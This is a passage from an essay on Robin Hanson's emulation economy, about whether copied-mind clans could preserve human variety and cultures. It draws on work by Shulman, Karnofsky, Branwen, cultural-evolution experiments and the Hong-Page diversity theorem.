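Hanson also thinks contracts could provide most of the gains that Shulman attributes to self-sacrifice. Before making a copy, an emulation could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Farmers who belonged to no superorganism have long faced starvation if their land didn't produce enough. And since clans would need property law to protect them from one another, applying it within a clan would take little extra effort.

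If this is right, clans without unusual loyalty could compete, and Shulman's prediction that superorganisms would dominate the market is much weaker. It makes less difference to human variety, because Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work, and a spur who ends under a contract has no more time to become a different person than one who ends out of devotion. Any divergence would have to happen among the longer-lived emulations that the spurs were copied from.

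In a postscript, Hanson grants that the workers in some range of jobs would probably all be copies of one highly trained emulation and would coordinate a bit more easily. He sees no reason to expect much more on larger scales. His arguments are reasons to doubt that a superorganism would take over the world through competition. They apply less to a government that already has power and wants to use resets to keep it. Such a government might accept some loss of efficiency in exchange for complete reliability, and its police force may not need much innovation.

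### Making a clan's values permanent

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has a similar worry about whole communities. In *Weak point in most important century lock in*, he observes that many emperors and dictators would have liked to keep their societies unchanged forever, but none could. Some of the obstacles might disappear in a society of digital people. They need not age or die, he writes in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, and whoever controlled their virtual surroundings could program the whole community to return to an earlier state if its leaders or main religion changed. He finds this disturbing, though he allows that the same method could protect human rights permanently.

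Hanson answered Karnofsky in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* He expects the people who run the computers to be able to read the surface of an emulation's mind, but he doubts this would help a ruler much more than hearing every conversation and controlling the news. Rebels could speak indirectly, and some enforcers would be lazy, corrupt or sympathetic. He worries more that most emulations would live in one or a few large cities, which would make a world government easier to establish.

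Shulman's resets would remove much of the protection that Hanson finds in bad enforcers. A guard who starts every shift from the same carefully tested state can't gradually become friends with a prisoner. But all the guards would have the same weaknesses, so a rebel who discovered an argument or a trick that worked on one could use it on the rest, at least until the government changed the saved state.

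A clan could also keep its values fixed without a tyrant. If the lawyer considers her 35-year-old self the real one, she may prefer to start new copies from that age and regard a 90-year-old copy's opinions as a kind of deterioration. Each copy could change during her own life, but new copies would not inherit those changes.

### How variety could grow back

For a clan to become more varied, its members must be able to pass on their changes. A copy who has changed her religion or learned to sing adds variety while she is running, but that variety is lost when she stops if employers only ever copy the standard lawyer. If she can save her own state and make copies from it, she can start a new branch of the clan, which can later branch again.

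A copy also needs enough time to become a different person. A short-lived copy, which Hanson calls a spur, may notice something odd in a lease, but she can't spend ten years in another trade or outlive a marriage. In 1994, before he described spurs, Hanson thought that once the most competitive emulations had taken over, how fast values could change would depend on how much people drifted with age or adapted to extreme circumstances. A society that wanted variety might therefore need to guarantee some copies long lives, even where a younger saved state would be cheaper to employ.

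How far copies grew apart would also depend on what they did with their time. The experiments with mice and flies suggest that identical individuals grow apart more when they have a lot to explore and something to learn. A thousand copies who spent 50 years checking leases in identical offices might end up less varied than a hundred who had moved between trades and worked with members of other clans. Copies would also need to be free to stop agreeing with their clan without somebody returning them to an earlier state.

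New children would mainly add the kinds of differences that adult copies lack at the start. Even a child grown from the lawyer's own genome would have a new brain and a new childhood. If she differed from the lawyer as much as identical twins raised apart differ from each other, the two would be half to two-thirds as far apart on a typical trait as strangers are. Children whose parents came from different clans would vary more.

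Hanson expects such children to be rare. He wrote in 1994 that early technology probably couldn't create a baby's brain or model how an uploaded child's brain would develop. Even once it could, he argued, a child would usually be a poor investment, because adults can also offer new perspectives, and more cheaply. But he thought the wish to have children might be the hardest human value to change, so some emulations may keep wanting children even when having them is unprofitable.

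## Whether a society of clans could keep many cultures

Copies who grew into different people might still share a culture. People learn culture from one another, so it can vary independently of temperament and talent. A thousand unrelated people who grew up in one town would differ widely in personality, but they would share a mother tongue and know the same songs. If a thousand copies of the contract lawyer instead settled in a hundred remote valleys and stayed there for five centuries, they would begin with one culture and might end with a hundred, even if everyone still had much the same personality.

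### How many languages would have a native speaker

The reference work Ethnologue lists 7,159 spoken languages, according to Cultural Infusion (2025). Even if 1,000 originals each had a different mother tongue, together they would natively speak only 14% of these languages.

A lottery would do much worse, because most languages have few speakers. Indigenous peoples make up about 6.2% of humanity but speak more than 4,000 of the world's languages. A random thousand people would include about 62 Indigenous people, so roughly 98% of those languages would have no native speaker among the originals. The missing languages could survive among biological humans, but if only the clans were left, nobody would remember growing up speaking them.

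If one of a language's 100,000 speakers became an original, a billion people could be speaking it within a few years. But they would all have learned it from the same parents, and one person rarely knows a whole culture. *The origins of human cumulative culture* describes a BaYaka hunter-gatherer community in Congo that collectively knew 32 medicinal plants, although no individual knew them all. If each adult knew a random half of the plants, one original would preserve 16 of them and five originals would preserve about 31. Anyone choosing only a thousand originals would therefore have to decide between including one person from each of a thousand peoples and including five from each of two hundred.

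### What an archive can keep

The clans could also inherit recordings, dictionaries and films, which can preserve a good deal but leave out whatever nobody thought to record. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, point out that Aboriginal Tasmanians passed on much of their knowledge through song, dance and stories. Some of what outsiders know about these traditions comes from the diaries of a colonial official, George Augustus Robinson, who often mentioned the Tasmanians' creation myths. A reader can learn from a diary that a dance existed, and perhaps what it was about, but would struggle to learn how to dance it.

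People can also depend on knowledge without being aware of it. Gwern Branwen's *What If Everyone Was A Clone?* imagines a clan of biological clones who are prone to coeliac disease and whose cooks never use gluten. Someone who left the clan might not find out that its food had been gluten-free until she fell ill years later, because the recipes alone wouldn't have shown this.

Archives work best when some people are still using what is in them. Hebrew became a mother tongue again after many centuries, but Jews had gone on reading and praying in it throughout.

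A stored scan of an uncopied speaker would preserve much more than a recording. It would contain everything she knew, including what she couldn't put into words, and running it would bring back somebody who could teach. If hers was the only scan, though, she would have nobody to talk to in her own language except her copies and her pupils. To keep a language alive, a clan world would do better to store and run scans of a whole village.

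### Teams as villages

New cultures can also form, and Hanson expects newly copied teams to develop distinct ones quickly. In the largest labour markets, a team's members would start together, socialise mostly with one another, and end or retire together. The clan would handle money, legal liability and wage bargaining, but he thinks its members would seldom meet, because avoiding direct meetings would help the clan stay united. According to *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014), emulations would base their identity less on individual personality and more on belonging to a particular team. A team would be something like a village, and a clan more like a distant but reliable family.

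Differences in speed could separate cultures further. Hanson expects emulations to cluster at certain speeds, each about eight times as fast as the one below. While people at one speed lived through a thousand years, those at the next speed up would live through eight thousand. Customs could change a great deal in that time, and he suggests emulations would think of other speed cultures as exotic places to visit. However, customs might change much more slowly if clans kept restarting workers from old saved states.

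Hanson also expects more ritual and religion than in rich countries today, perhaps including more group singing. A blog post, *rituali e religione* (2016), collects the passages of his book that explain why. Growing wealth has moved industrial societies away from tradition and conformity, but emulations would be poor. Selection for productivity would also favour religious people. Hanson thinks the major religions could adapt, as they have for thousands of years, though they would have to decide, for example, whether an emulation sins by making a spur who then sins. But he notes that more religious regions are less innovative today, so if innovation mattered enough to the emulation economy, its people might be less religious than we are.

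A more religious society wouldn't necessarily have more religions. A thousand originals would probably include followers of all the largest faiths but miss most of the small ones.

Other parts of culture would become more uniform. Hanson expects less variety in products, because competition would favour cheap and functional goods. Branwen expects product variety among clones to fall by orders of magnitude, and mass production to make goods several times cheaper. Hanson thinks emulations would still tell stories about conflict and broken rules in ancestral settings, but many of the characters would come from well-known clans, and the stories would also serve as marketing. Stories with a small cast could still be good, since audiences can enjoy seeing a familiar character in a new situation, but storytellers would have less reason to invent new kinds of characters.

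### Private languages and clan secrets

In *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, Branwen imagines clans with much more separate cultures. Some identical twins develop private languages, families have their own catchphrases, and small closed groups drift from jargon towards dialect. Branwen concludes that any large enough clan would develop its own language and use a common one with outsiders, somewhat like the Amish, who speak a German dialect at home and English with everyone else.

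Clans would also guard their knowledge. A clan's schools could refine their lessons on thousands of nearly identical pupils, and its doctors could run very precise experiments on nearly identical patients. But the results might not apply to people outside the clan. Branwen jokes that scientists in this world "can cure cancer in Mikes". Testing discoveries on outsiders would mostly help a clan's competitors, so much knowledge would stay secret and science would suffer.

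This would be a world with many cultures but few kinds of people. But Branwen's clones grow up together, whereas Hanson's emulations start as adults and spend their days with members of other clans. Languages develop among people who talk to each other constantly, so I would expect team dialects to be more common than clan languages in Hanson's world. Employers would also have reasons to keep the clans mixed. In *Cooperate or Specialize*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicts that firms and cities would watch for nepotism within clans and avoid relying too heavily on any one clan. Branwen's picture fits better if clans live apart, as Shulman's superorganisms might.

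Even millions of team cultures could be a poor replacement for what humanity has now. They would all be recent offshoots of the few cultures the originals brought with them, and each would disappear when its team ended unless somebody copied the team's members late in their careers.

### An experiment on separate groups

Separate cultures may be useful to people outside them, because ideas that develop apart can later combine. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, tested this with 144 students in groups of six. Each student had 72 attempts to mix a remedy for an imaginary virus and earned more money for better remedies. They began with six ingredients and combined three at a time. Two of the 56 possible mixtures unlocked a new ingredient, and each new ingredient opened a separate path of discoveries. To get past the third discovery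 on either path, students needed the third discovery from both.

In twelve of the groups, everyone saw everyone else's results after each attempt. Each of the other twelve groups worked as three pairs. For the first half of the game, students in these groups saw only their partner's results, and after that individuals occasionally visited another pair for three attempts.

The fully connected groups did better at first, but none of them completed both paths. The students quickly copied success, and once a group had made progress on one path, the other no longer seemed worth exploring. Seven of the twelve divided groups completed both paths and then combined them. In three of the five that failed, all the pairs happened to take the same path.

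The useful variety came from keeping these students apart for a while, not from choosing them for being different, so copies of one person might benefit from separation too. But copies might also be more likely to make the same first choice. If every pair has an even chance of taking either path, three pairs will all take the same one 25% of the time. If the pairs consist of copies who take their favourite path 90% of the time, this rises to 73%. With a hundred such pairs choosing independently, however, the chance that all of them take the favourite path is only about one in 38,000. A very large clan could therefore explore unlikely options because it has so many members, provided they didn't all hear about the first success.

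Derex and Boyd caution that copying was effortless in their game. Outside the laboratory, small isolated groups can lose skills, so some contact is probably better than complete separation or complete connection. The game was also designed to reward combining the two paths. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, better-connected groups did better, but players could reach any solution without making earlier discoveries first.

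In the computer model in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019), putting people with different abilities next to each other always helped. When people differed in knowledge, keeping similar people together worked better in the long run because it preserved differences across the whole network. Hanson's teams would come close to this, since their members would come from different clans but share a team culture that other teams lacked. If employers kept replacing varied teams with copies of the most successful one, much of the benefit would disappear.

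### Does a larger population keep more skills?

A clan society would have an enormous population, and some anthropologists think a large population by itself helps a culture become more complex. In a model by Joseph Henrich, young people learn a skill from the best practitioner, and most end up a little worse than their teacher. In a large population, somebody is likely to match or surpass the teacher, and the next generation learns from that person. In a small population, the skill may decline because nobody does as well as the teacher.

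Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the idea on ten groups of Pacific islands. They report in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* that, around the time of early European contact, islands with small populations had simpler fishing tools. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, they scored a stick for prying clams off a reef as one unit and a baited bamboo crab trap with 16 working parts as 16.

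Vaesen and colleagues reject the theory. They object that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that the model doesn't reliably produce its result unless people seek out highly skilled teachers. They found eight studies that compared population size with at least one rival explanation, such as the risk of food shortages, and only two, including Kline and Boyd's, supported population size. Neither of those two accounted for larger societies having more specialists. The theory may fit some societies better than others. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* found a clear link in 40 farming and herding groups, while *Expanding the causal menu* reports that among hunter-gatherers, the complexity of tools depends more on environmental risk than on population density.

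Having more people to learn from can even hinder improvement. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* describes an experiment with paper planes in which flight distances improved over successive generations of participants when each learned from one earlier participant, but not when each learned from two or four. Participants with more people to learn from may have had too much to remember.

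Even if Henrich is right, a million copies wouldn't be equivalent to a million unrelated learners. The best of a thousand unrelated people is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average at a skill. If copies of one average person varied only 30% as much as unrelated people do, the best of a million copies would be only about 1.5 standard deviations above average. The thousand unrelated people would be far more likely to produce an exceptional canoe builder.

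Emulation would also remove the problem that makes skills decline in the model. A master canoe builder wouldn't need a gifted pupil, because a copy of her would already know everything she knew. Her skill would be safe as long as somebody paid for the copies or stored her saved state. Pacific fishing tools are therefore a poor basis for predicting what would happen to clans, whichever side is right about the islands.

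### The theorem about diverse problem-solvers

The best-known mathematical argument for variety of thinking comes from Lu Hong and Scott Page, in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They treat a problem as a set of possible answers, one of which is best. A solver is a fixed rule that starts from any answer and moves to one at least as good. Solvers work in relay, each beginning where the last one stopped. The theorem assumes that:

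- no solver reaches the best answer from every starting point;
- wherever the group gets stuck short of the best answer, some solver in the pool can find an improvement;
- one solver is better on average than all the others.

Under these conditions, a large enough group of randomly drawn solvers will beat an equally large group of the best individual performers.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), shows why with a die. Each face stands for one of six solvers, and fifty rolls choose a group of fifty. The group has an over 99.9% chance of including all six solvers, who by assumption always find the best answer together. Rolling the die 10,000 times instead gives a larger pool, and the fifty best performers in it are almost certainly all copies of the best solver. Because a solver is a fixed rule, the fifty copies get stuck in the same places as one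 copy would.

Thompson concludes that the theorem is little more than a restatement of its assumptions. It also needs an extra condition that Hong and Page left out, such as that no two answers are equally good. She argues that it can't guide ordinary hiring either, because an employer would need to be able to make many clones of every applicant.

In a world of emulations, employers could do that. But the theorem also assumes that copies working together achieve no more than one of them alone. Thompson writes that ten copies of an algorithm would paint the same wall of a house ten times, while ten people probably wouldn't. A million copied lawyers could divide up a case as people would, and after a few years they would know different things. The theorem fits copies best when they are spurs, all started from one saved state and set to work on the same problem in the same way. Even then, it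 is only an argument against depending on one clan. Six kinds of solver are enough in Thompson's example, so a thousand clans might be more than enough, but the theorem doesn't show how many a real problem needs.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which bears more directly on how employers would choose originals. Their solvers searched for the highest value among 2,000 points on a circle, and each used three step lengths between 1 and 20. A group of ten random solvers did better than a group of the ten best. Thompson repeated the simulation and printed examples of both groups, in which the ten best solvers used only ten of the twenty step lengths between them, while the random ten used nineteen. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* uses the term "expert homogeneity" for the tendency of people who are best at the same task to go about it in similar ways. Employers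 who picked originals for success at the same jobs could end up with a similar overlap in methods.

Thompson denies that diversity explains the result. When she assembled groups with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, they did worse than a typical random group. This is strong evidence against the measure, but perhaps not against diversity. The measure treats a solver with steps 10, 6 and 17 as completely different from one with steps 17, 10 and 6, although they differ only in which step they try first.

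Later work gives little reason to rely on the simulation. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated Hong and Page's models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but the models can't reliably show when. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) dropped the assumptions about clones and derived a theorem in which ability beats diversity.

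### Few originals or strong competition?

Even if everyone alive became an original, much of the world's culture could disappear once they had to compete for work as Hanson describes. Every language would start with all its speakers, but Hanson expects the emulation economy to eliminate less productive practices faster than ours does. Employers would probably prefer workers who shared a language, and emulations who earned barely enough to pay for their hardware could spend little time on customs that didn't help them work. A slow and difficult craft with no customers might die out, though a religion that kept a team loyal might do well.

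Hanson thinks something similar is already happening among billions of unrelated people. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Robin Hanson on Beware Cultural Drift*, he borrows the literary scholar Stanley Fish's term "boutique multiculturalism". He says the dominant culture welcomes many kinds of food, clothes and holidays, but not fundamentally different values about gender, family or religion.

Suppose there were only forty originals, but their society restrained competition and let communities of long-lived copies develop separately. They would start with at most about forty mother tongues. After some centuries of experienced time they might have hundreds of cultures again, but none would continue the thousands of earlier cultures that had no member among the forty.

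Having few originals would therefore do most of its damage at the start, to existing cultures. Competition would act later, eroding the cultures that survived and limiting which new ones could replace them. I think competition would matter more in the long run, because it could narrow culture however many originals there were. Even if the originals included a speaker of every known language, few of those languages would last long if their speakers had to give them up to find work.
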